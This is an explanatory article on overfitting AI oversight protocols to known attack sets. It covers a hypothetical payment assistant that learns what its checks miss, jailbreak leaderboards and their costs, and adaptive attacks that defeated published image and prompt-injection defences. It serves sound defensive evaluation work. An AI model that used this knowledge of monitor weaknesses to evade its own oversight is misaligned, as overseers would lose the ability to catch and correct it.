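# Overfitting Oversight Protocols to Known Attack Strategies

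## What an oversight protocol is, and how tuning inflates its test score

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for checking, limiting or correcting an AI system's work, using people, trusted software or both. An organisation needs one to use an AI system that it does not fully trust, since the system may make mistakes, be manipulated by an outsider or deliberately act against its operators. Designers often test a protocol by attacking it, repairing whatever failed and attacking it again, frequently with the same attacks. The protocol's test score rises, but some of the rise may mean only that the protocol now detects those particular attacks. This is called overfitting, a term from statistics for when a model matches its sample better than it matches the world the sample came from.

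Much of the evidence on the problem comes from neighbouring fields such as intrusion detection, defences of AI models against hostile inputs, game-playing programs, cryptography and blind audits. Applying it to oversight protocols is an inference, and the fit is imperfect because the people who attack a fraud detector are outsiders, whereas designers of oversight protocols often worry about attacks by the supervised system itself. Tuning inflates the test score in the same way in both cases.

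### A payment assistant and its checkers

A company might use an AI assistant to prepare payments to suppliers. Before any money moves, a small program that the company trusts gives each payment a suspicion score. Someone in the accounts department reads the few payments with the highest scores and can release, correct or stop each one. The rest go through without human review.

Banks already handle card transactions in much this way. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating fraud investigations, their models give each transaction a risk score and pass those above a threshold to a human analyst. Real systems also routinely send the analyst a random sample of transactions, which is the only part of the procedure that doesn't depend on someone having foreseen the fraud.

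Versions for AI agents are appearing too. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, published SAFR, a framework developed with banks and technology firms. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Fintech News Singapore, the checkpoint can approve an action, reject it, send it to a person, or let it proceed with a flag. SAFR is a proposal for industry and has no regulatory force (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions*, 2026).

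*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer (here the assistant, and any staff who work with it) from an oversight layer that monitors the task and can intervene in it. It defines human oversight as requiring at least one person, with technology as optional support. An oversight protocol need not include a person, so "oversight protocol" is a broader term in that respect.

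*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the human role in automated decisions, argues that a person who merely rubber-stamps the output provides no meaningful oversight. It interprets the European Union's AI Act as requiring more than that for high-risk systems. Having a person in the procedure is therefore not enough by itself, and someone has to measure how often the program and the reviewer together stop a bad payment.

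The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of attacks that a defence detects or stops. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The two don't always add up to 100%, because an attack can get past every check and still fail for a reason unrelated to the defence.

A catch rate means little unless we also know how many payments people had to review. A protocol that sent every payment to a human would catch a great deal but be useless. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, calculated that one human review cost 143 times the median payment in their data, which was $0.007. Supplier invoices are larger, but the designer still has to fix the review budget first and compare catch rates only at the same budget. Otherwise, a "repair" may raise the catch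 rate only by flagging more payments.

### The tuning cycle

A designer can test such a protocol by having a red team play a misbehaving system. A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a defence to test it. By the 1960s, the US military was using the name for staff who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024).

The red team starts with an attack strategy, also called an attack policy, which is a general plan for getting a harmful action past the defence. Attacks that rely on the same idea and differ only in detail form an attack family. For example, redirecting genuine payments to the wrong account would be one family, even if the suppliers and amounts vary. The specific attacks the team ends up using make up the attack set.

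Suppose the red team writes 200 attacks, forty in each of five families, and the protocol catches 70% of them. The designers read the sixty that got through. They adjust the scoring program to give similar payments higher scores, and they add a line or two to the reviewer's checklist. Then they run the same 200 attacks again, and the protocol catches 85%. After another round of repairs it catches 95%, and they stop and report that figure.

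Changing a defence in response to its test results is called tuning. The designers did not cheat, and each repair may have fixed a real weakness. But by the last run they had studied every attack in the set that had ever got through, so that run cannot show whether the protocol is good at spotting bad payments in general or only these 200.

Banks run a similar loop in live operation. They usually feed the findings of an investigation back into the detection system as new rules or training data, as *FAA Framework* describes. But criminals keep supplying the bank with new cases, while the red team's attack set changes only when somebody decides to change it. Some developers do change it. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises on AI models and found that some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to choose which risks to probe next.

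*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers commonly evaluate language model defences on a fixed dataset of known attacks. Many designers also build specific attack examples into the defence, for instance by training on them. Because the available datasets are so small, Nasr and colleagues see "a high risk of overfitting".

### The gap between the reported and the true worst case

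A little notation makes the problem exact. Let c(P, a) be the chance that protocol P catches attack a. Let S be the set of attacks that the red team tested and A the set of all attacks available to the attacker, so that S is part of A. Then:

- reported worst case = the minimum of c(P, a) over all a in S
- true worst case = the minimum of c(P, a) over all a in A
- gap g(P) = reported worst case − true worst case

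The gap can't be negative, because every attack in S is also in A, so the most damaging attack in A is at least as damaging as any in S. The gap is zero only if S contains an attack as damaging as any in A. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) states the same inequality for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. In that version, the minimum is taken over classes of technique, and the tester makes a best effort within each class.

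No one can list every attack in A. The set also depends on the attacker, since a more capable AI system has more attacks available. Enlarging A can only lower the true worst case or leave it unchanged.

Some gap exists before any tuning. Tuning overfits when it raises the score on the tests used by more than it raises the score on other attacks. The amount of overfitting is the growth in the gap, g(P₁) − g(P₀), where P₀ is the protocol before tuning and P₁ is the protocol afterwards.

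The payment example shows the difference. Suppose seven attack families exist and the red team thought of five. For simplicity, assume each figure in the table is the true chance that the protocol catches an attack of that family.

| Attack family | In the attack set? | Catch rate before tuning | Catch rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 60% | 95% |
| B | yes | 65% | 95% |
| C | yes | 70% | 95% |
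| D | yes | 75% | 95% |
| E | yes | 80% | 95% |
| F | no | 50% | 50% |
| G | no | 65% | 65% |

Before tuning, the reported worst case was 60% and the true worst case was 50%, a gap of 10 points. After tuning, the designers report a worst case of 95%. The average over all seven families is about 84%, but an attacker who can choose any family picks F, so the true worst case is still 50%. The gap has grown to 45 points, and the 35-point increase is due to overfitting.

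If the repairs had been more general, they might have raised F and G to 85% as well. The designers would still have reported 95% and overstated the worst case by 10 points, the same as at the start, so there would have been no overfitting.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* contains a real gap of this kind with no tuning on attacks behind it. Srivastava and Paul ran a set of detectors against twenty classes of fraud. They set the alarm thresholds on honest traffic only, to a review budget of 10%, and never let the results on fraud influence the setting. The detectors caught five classes more than 88% of the time. On eight they did no better than chance, meaning that they flagged fraud no more often than they flagged honest customers. (One of the eight was a control that no detector in the set could have seen.)

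The twenty catch rates range from zero to 100% and average about 41%. The five best average 95%. A tester who happened to choose only those five classes would have reported in good faith that the system worked very well, without having tuned it. The traffic is simulated, and the authors work for the company that makes the detectors. Each class has only about thirty cases, so a single catch rate could be off by 19 points either way, but that error is far too small to explain the full range.

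### Average case and worst case

In the seven-family example, tuning raised the average over all families from 66% to 84%. The protocol is now much better against an attacker who picks a family at random, but it has not improved against one who knows where the weak spot is.

Which of these figures matters depends on how the attacker chooses its attacks. If the assistant's bad payments are honest mistakes, they are unrelated to the protocol's weaknesses, and the average makes sense as long as the designer weights each kind of mistake by how often it occurs. Much the same is true of a system that misbehaves on purpose but knows nothing about the checks. If that system can learn what the checks miss, by reading about them or by trial and error, its chances of success depend on the minimum rather than the average. Most real attackers probably fall between these cases, which is a reason to report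 both figures and state what the attacker knows.

Security researchers strongly favour the minimum. Nasr and colleagues judge a defence by how it holds up against the strongest attacker, one who adapts to its design and has ample computing power. They add that partial success is less useful in security than elsewhere. A program that recognises only the cats in its training photographs and a few others is still of some use, but attackers look for the cases that a defence has not learned. This matters even more on the payment systems that Srivastava and Paul measured, where a settled transaction is irreversible and one success may be all the attacker wants.

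Damianakis and Psounis point out that an average over tested attacks also doesn't reflect weaknesses to attack techniques that the test leaves out, or any fixes for those weaknesses. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on the robustness of AI models, lists eight assumptions that the literature relies on without checking. Two of them are that results on a fixed set of attacks represent safety and that average robustness is close to worst-case robustness.

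Even an intensive search for attacks can miss the strongest one. Damianakis and Psounis cite results in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one technique. The restricted attacker did better despite having fewer options, presumably because the general attacker never explored that technique properly.

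### Three errors in one score

A reported catch rate can mislead for three separate reasons, and they call for different cures.

The simplest source of error is chance, because a finite test is only a sample. If the protocol catches all forty attacks in a family, its true catch rate there could still be as low as 93%, at 95% confidence. Srivastava and Paul calculated that they would need at least 97 cases in each class to reduce the margin of error to ten points. Chance can also make the protocol look worse than it is. With five families, forty attacks per family and a true catch rate of 95% in each, the worst measured rate will typically be between 90% and 93%, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to fall below its true value. The rule that the reported worst case never falls below the true one therefore holds for true catch rates but can fail for measured ones.

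Choosing the version that scored best pushes the reported score in only one direction, upward. Suppose the designers try ten versions of the protocol on the same 200 attacks. If each version really catches 80% and luck affects each run independently, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average, and the designers will publish that version with that score. A designer who keeps each repair that raises the score and discards each one that lowers it is making the same kind of selection, one step at a time. The size of this error in practice has to be measured, and it is less obvious than this arithmetic makes it seem.

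The test can also leave out whole families of attacks. In the table above, this error accounts for the whole gap between 95% and 50%, because the table includes no chance variation and no protocol that won by luck. Adding more attacks from families A to E does not fix the error, even if the attacks are newly written, although new ones would reveal a protocol that had merely memorised the original 200.

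The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report*, published in 2026, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and explains that the second needs wider error margins. This distinction has the same limit, because the margins cover only questions similar to those in the test, not a family of attacks that resembles none of them.

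Tests miss families of attacks for ordinary reasons. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teamers with limited time returned to areas where harmful output was easy to produce, which could leave harder areas completely untested. Automated searches can also concentrate on what already works. In one comparison that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a search that only refined successful attacks had a higher attack success rate than a purely exploratory search (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). Researchers also leave out attacks by custom. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors (hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model), found that researchers kept testing against a narrow and arguably outdated group of attacks. It recommends prioritising diverse categories of attacks over a larger number of attacks.

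Selection and missing families can also combine. *PixSim* (2026) simulates instant-payment fraud in which human analysts have limited time. In one scenario, a review policy with a threshold and blocking caught 57% of the fraud, and a policy that took account of the analysts' capacity caught 52%, a difference small enough to be noise. In another scenario, the threshold policy caught 24% and the capacity-aware policy 40%. A designer who had tested only in the first scenario would have picked the threshold policy, with no sign from the results that it does much worse in the other scenario.

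It takes some care to tell the errors apart after the fact. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) faced the same difficulty with image-recognition programs. They built new versions of two well-known test sets by following the original procedures, and every program they tried scored lower on the new pictures. They split the drop into parts due to random sampling, researchers having adapted their programs to the old test, and differences between the old and new pictures. Their evidence suggested that the drop came mostly from the new pictures being slightly harder.

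A drop in score on new attacks does not prove overfitting, because the new attacks may be harder. A better check is to run the untuned protocol on them too. If both versions drop by the same amount, the new attacks are harder. If the tuned version drops much more, tuning is the more likely cause. This check takes little extra work if the developers saved the untuned version.

### What would count as a fair test

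The designers of the payment protocol could test it in several ways before they publish a number. They could arrange for held-out attacks, which are kept from them until the defence is finished. NIST runs an evaluation programme for AI models on this principle, with blind data in a sequestered environment. The designers could also commission adaptive attacks, which somebody develops against this particular defence, using knowledge of it or feedback from it. The choice between fixed and adaptive attacks can change the result a good deal. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Or the designers could hold a post-design round, in which a red team writes new attacks after they have stopped changing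 the defence.

These arrangements overlap, and each has a drawback. Held-out attacks may all come from families that the designers already know. With an adaptive attacker, the result depends on the attacker's skill and budget, which makes two protocols hard to compare. A post-design round stops being an independent test once the designers fix the flaws it found and report the score of the repaired protocol. The inequality between the reported and the true worst case is not in dispute, but it doesn't settle which of these drawbacks to accept or what test would justify reporting a safety figure.

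## The case for a fixed, shared set of attacks

Designers could settle many arguments about test design by running one agreed set of attacks on every protocol. The idea has the most support among people who study jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around an AI model's safeguards so that it helps with something its developer has forbidden. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge such safeguards or compare them across models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, so a buyer can learn that the model has improved but not whether it is any good.

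A shared set of attacks gives everyone the same test, which outsiders can repeat to check the results. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, presents the consortium's jailbreak benchmark as a standardised framework for this reason.

Rerunning a fixed set of attacks also catches old failures that return, a practice software engineers call regression testing. The company with the payment assistant could rerun its 200 attacks whenever it changed the scoring program or moved to a new model. If a payment that the protocol used to stop now goes through, the company has found a definite failure, whether or not the 200 attacks represent all possible attacks.

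The case for a fixed set of attacks is strongest when a defence fails. A protocol that does not stop publicly known attacks is not ready for use, and its designers can learn this without paying people to invent new ones.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that puts this approach into practice. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of four leading models in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

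They collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 disguise the request, reinforce it or follow it up. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team sampled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same techniques. They tested each model on all 1,500.

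Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have taken too many resources, so the team screened the attacks first. An attack had to work on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in that area. Timm and colleagues call an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

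| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks were therefore universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area.

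The average cost is what the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, but must confirm that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries attacks one at a time and stops at the first confirmed success, adjusting for near-duplicates. On this measure, Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. (FAR.AI's launch page describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every area, which seems inconsistent with that result.) The choice of measure can change a price greatly, as with Grok in the cyber area, which is $24 on the launch page and $206 by the second method. The models rank in the same order either way, though, and all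 the prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools.

Although none of the 1,000 randomly drawn attacks was a universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of the pool could still be, at 95% confidence. In a pool of 100 million, that would be 300,000 attacks. All 500 expert-guided attacks also failed, which makes so large a number less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

Because the test is repeatable, Timm and colleagues could also compare Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's biology attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, so a developer who had tested only biology would have reported a success.

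### Why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably get a model's help in the areas tested. Timm and colleagues chose this bar because several developers already meet it with defences they have described publicly. A model that fails is therefore behind the state of the art, and better engineering could have prevented the failure.

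Passing proves much less, because the standard leaves out attacks that repeatedly query the target and adjust to its responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the most robust models. The standard also covers only ordinary chat, so passing doesn't show how a model behaves as an agent. FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks as well, and it calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

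One finding suggests that a low-effort standard test can find many of a model's weak areas. In the two weaker models, random attacks did best in almost exactly the same areas as the expert's attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The expert had mostly found more ways to succeed in those areas. But the expert was working with the same 67 techniques, so the agreement is weak evidence about techniques outside the list.

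Another problem with the ranking is that it uses only attack results, so a model that refused every request would come top. FORTRESS, a leaderboard from Scale Labs, gives each model a second score for how often it refuses harmless requests. A shared test of oversight protocols would need something similar, such as a fixed review budget.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Using the same attacks does not by itself make two scores comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much like the survival rate in a drug trial. What it estimates is the chance that an attack succeeds, for a defined range of goals and under defined conditions. Two rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. For most comparisons of defences, that means four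 things should match:

- **Goal:** what the attacker has to achieve for an attempt to count as a success.
- **Population of attempts:** the range of harmful requests, and the attacker's knowledge and resources.
- **Judge:** the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, which must also make errors at the same rates on both systems.
- **Counting rule:** how the results of several attempts combine into one success or failure.

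An attack's goal can also be badly chosen. In a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues used ten requests to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined those requests and found only one that a model would clearly break the rules by answering. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so the high success rate in that category was a poor sign of danger.

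The condition on the judge is stricter than it looks. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of true successes that the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

A judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two equally vulnerable systems and still make one look much safer. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both. If the judge recognises 90% of successes on the first system and counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If it recognises 76% of successes on the second and counts 16% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 46%. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64%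 for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

The counting rule can do the same. Suppose a red team tries 100 different bad payments on two protocols. Protocol X always misses the same 20 and stops the other 80. Protocol Y has a 10% chance of missing each payment, independently on each attempt.

| Counting rule | Attack success rate, X | Attack success rate, Y | Safer protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each payment | 20% | 10% | Y |
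| At least one success in ten attempts at each payment | 20% | 65% | X |

Either rule can be right, depending on what happens after the company catches a bad payment. If the company switches the assistant off the first time, a single attempt is the better guide. If it only blocks the payment and the assistant can try again, the company should worry about the second row.

Published work often compares attack methods on unequal terms. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

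FAR.AI's leaderboard meets these conditions well, because all four models faced the same requests, attacks, automated judge and 75% threshold. The judge is the weakest point. Timm and colleagues checked it against human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed about 24% of true successes, with similar rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The sample contained no true successes against the Claude and GPT models, so the judge's miss rate on those is unknown. That rate would have to be extremely high to explain a difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none, so the judge's errors probably don't change the ranking.

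### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers working on image classifiers tried to standardise a strong test some years earlier. An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier mislabels it. Many defences had looked strong only because they were tested against weak attacks. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of several attacks with no settings to adjust, so designers could no longer get a good score by setting up the attack badly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then used AutoAttack as its standard test for ranking defences. AutoAttack is more demanding than a fixed list of attacks because it uses the same method each time but computes new alterations for each classifier.

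Researchers had hoped for a test that would reliably score any new defence, and AutoAttack partly meets that goal. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) credit it with making the field much more rigorous and call it the "de facto gold standard". They also found that it badly overrates defences that add spare categories to the classifier to absorb altered pictures, because its fixed objective does not account for those categories.

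On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, one such defence labelled 58.61% of the pictures correctly under AutoAttack, but only 29.52% under an attack that Yu and colleagues built for this type of defence. The accuracy of two related defences fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. A shorter version of the new attack reduced the first defence's accuracy to 32.01% in 100 steps, while AutoAttack takes 4,900, so more computation does not explain the difference.

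Yu and colleagues describe these defences as strategically exploiting the test, though the designers may not have intended this. When a whole field ranks its defences with one tool, the selection error described earlier favours those that the tool overrates.

### A published set becomes a design target

The main objection to a shared set is that designers will tune their protocols to it once they know what it contains. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI rewrote the public attacks they collected because they expect providers to patch the exact wording of widely circulated ones. They also suggest that developers could use the same approach to generate millions of attacks as data for improving their safeguards. This is sensible, but a developer that does it has tuned on the leaderboard's techniques, and its next score will partly reflect that. FAR.AI also gave frontier developers an unredacted version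 of its findings so that they could fix the flaws, which means the people who tune the defences have some details that the public cannot see.

Supporters can reply that a shared set can be updated. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences change, and it can already draw another 1,000 combinations from its pool of 100 million. New draws would still use the same 67 techniques, though, so they have the same limit as newly written attacks from families A to E in the payment example. Adding new techniques would update the set more thoroughly, but scores on version 2 couldn't be compared with scores on version 1 unless someone reran the older models, which their developers may have withdrawn by then.

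The other reply is to hide part of the set. Scale Labs adds private prompts to its public data to prevent contamination, in which test material ends up in a model's training data. Hiding whole families of attack would go further. But one attraction of a shared set is that outsiders can repeat the test. They can't repeat a hidden one, and they have to trust whoever keeps it. The hidden part also becomes less useful as designers learn from the results what it contains.

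Under both replies, a high score is evidence about other attacks only to the extent that the designers have not tuned their protocol on the set, and preventing such tuning means giving up some comparability or openness. A low score is evidence of a weakness whether or not they tuned on the set, provided the judge is sound. A fixed set is therefore a reasonable entry requirement for an oversight protocol and a good regression test after each repair.

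## The case for attacks designed after the defence is finished

When the attack set is fixed, designers can tune the protocol to it. Outside the test, attackers usually act after the designers, because the protocol must be running before anyone can try to get past it, and they may have studied it first. Many security researchers therefore want tests in which the designers finish the defence before someone who knows how it works develops attacks against it.

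Nasr and colleagues trace their assumption that the attacker is well equipped and knows the design to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military cryptography in 1883. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key.

### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose the reviewer in the payment example only has time to check either bank details or amounts. Checking bank details catches 90% of payments redirected to a wrong account and 20% of inflated invoices. Checking amounts catches 20% of the redirected payments and 90% of the inflated invoices.

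If the assistant has to commit to one kind of fraud before the company writes its protocol, the company picks the matching check and catches 90%. If the company commits first and the assistant knows what it chose, the assistant picks the other fraud and the company catches 20%. With c(P, a) again standing for the chance that protocol P catches attack a:

- attacker commits first: min over a of [max over P of c(P, a)] = 90%
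- designers commit first: max over P of [min over a of c(P, a)] = 20%

The second value can never exceed the first, whatever the protocols and attacks. A test on a published attack set measures something close to the first value, but a company facing an informed attacker gets the second.

The company can recover part of the loss by tossing a coin for each payment to decide which check to run. It then catches 55% of either kind of fraud, even if the assistant knows about the coin, as long as the assistant can't predict the toss, which serves as the key.

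In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call an attack adaptive only if the attacker constructs it after the designers have completely specified the defence. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker has to start again with knowledge of the new version. They compare a final round of these attacks to evaluating a finished model on its test data.

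### What the attacker may know

Knowing how a defence works can mean several things. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested defences at three levels of attacker knowledge. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers partly by the feedback they get. The table combines the two schemes and applies them to the payment assistant.

| Access | What the attacker has | In the payment example |
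|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | No idea that the defence exists | The assistant acts as if nobody checked |
| Limited knowledge | The type of defence and how the designers trained it, but not the finished detector | It knows that a program scores payments and roughly how |
| Queries, outputs only | Repeated attempts, with only the final result visible | It learns whether each payment went through |
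| Queries with scores | Repeated attempts, with numerical scores visible | It also sees each suspicion score |
| Full access ("white box") | Everything, including the detector's internal parameters | It has its own copy of the scoring program |

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a defence at more than one level of attacker knowledge. They start with a strong attack by someone unaware of the defence, because a defence that fails at this level will fail at the others. Then they try an attacker with full access. The levels in between are worth testing only if the uninformed attack failed and the fully informed one succeeded.

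According to Athalye and colleagues, a convincing test should at least give the attacker the model's architecture and training method and allow queries. Designers can reasonably keep some other details secret, such as the random choices a defence makes while running.

### What three re-tests of image defences found

The best record of what happens when the attacker moves second comes from work on image classifiers, the field that produced AutoAttack.

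Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures, using attacks built for each one. The original tests had mostly used weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of the pictures made by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to avoid the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Some designers had also tested on only one collection of pictures. One detector worked on handwritten digits because those pictures have blank borders, but it did not work on colour photographs.

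The most instructive case was a detector that uses randomness. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack largely failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They worked out why, revised the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. Designers who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported, quite honestly, that their defence caught most attacks by a fully informed opponent. (Carlini and Wagner still rated this detector the best of the ten, because on photographs the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them.)

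Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Each claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven of them disrupted the signal that attack programs usually follow when they search for a harmful alteration. The harmful alterations still existed, but the usual search couldn't find them. With better searches, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Three of the seven show what the original tests had missed:

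| Defence | Gap in the original test | Pictures labelled correctly under attack, original test | Same, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | The designers dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning each picture before classifying it | They dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and costly | 46% | 9% |
| Recoding the pixels, plus training on attacks | They trained and tested against the same weak attack | 80% | 30% |

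The last row is a clear case of overfitting. An earlier method, which trained on stronger attacks and didn't recode the pixels, kept about 50% of pictures correct. The new defence scored 30 points higher in its own test but 20 points lower against a good attack.

The defence's designers already had evidence that their full-access attack was poor. It left their model's accuracy at 80%, while an attack made without access to the model had cut it to 67%. Extra access can't make a competent attacker weaker, since an attacker can always ignore it. Designers of an oversight protocol can use the same check. If a red team that has read the scoring program gets fewer bad payments through than one that hasn't, they need a better red team before they can draw any conclusion about the protocol.

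The claims for the other two defences were modest but accurate. Both defences trained the classifier on attacks. Under attack, one still labelled 47% of pictures correctly and the other 15%.

By 2020 researchers had acted on much of this criticism. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, nearly all of which had already been tested this way.

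Often the designers had taken an attack that defeated an earlier defence and run it on their own without rethinking it, so the test was not really adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful fitting to the defence.

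The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not because they were easy targets, and reported on every one they selected. When they contacted the designers, all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

The underlying problem is still unsolved. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled current commercial models with methods known for about a decade.

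### Twelve defences of language models

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. In October 2025 they published new tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

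The team used four types of attacker. The first needed access to a model's internal calculations. The second was a language model that learned from rewards which attempts worked. In the third, a language model proposed attacks and a search program kept and refined the promising ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team chose the attackers it thought most likely to succeed, and checked the successful attacks by hand in case they had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

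| Type of defence | Defences | Attack success rate in the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
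| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 95% |

MetaSecAlign is the clearest example of the contrast, because its designers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model with extra training against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested it and the original Llama on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The extra training cut the attack success rate from 35% to 5% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but only from 100% to 96% against the search attacker, which developed its attacks for the model.

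The training did slow the attacker down. The search typically needed 37 queries to find its first success on MetaSecAlign, compared with 14 on the original Llama. That gain is small if the attacker can easily make more queries.

Some combinations were harder to break. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search attacker succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. It succeeded in 75% with no added defence, so some of the defences contributed little or nothing. AgentDojo's fixed attacks did not reveal this, because they scored 0% on GPT-5 Mini with every defence and with none.

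Nasr and colleagues also compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. Hundreds of people may have tried a given scenario, while the program had a single run of up to 800 queries, so this doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. The program relied on a language model from 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap. But the results show that a defence can survive a capable automated attacker and still have a weakness that some person will find.

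### Attacks that carry over to new tasks

An attack can be overfitted too. If a red team keeps revising an attack until it works on one email, the team may have found a quirk of that email rather than a weakness in the defence, in which case the success rate would overstate the danger.

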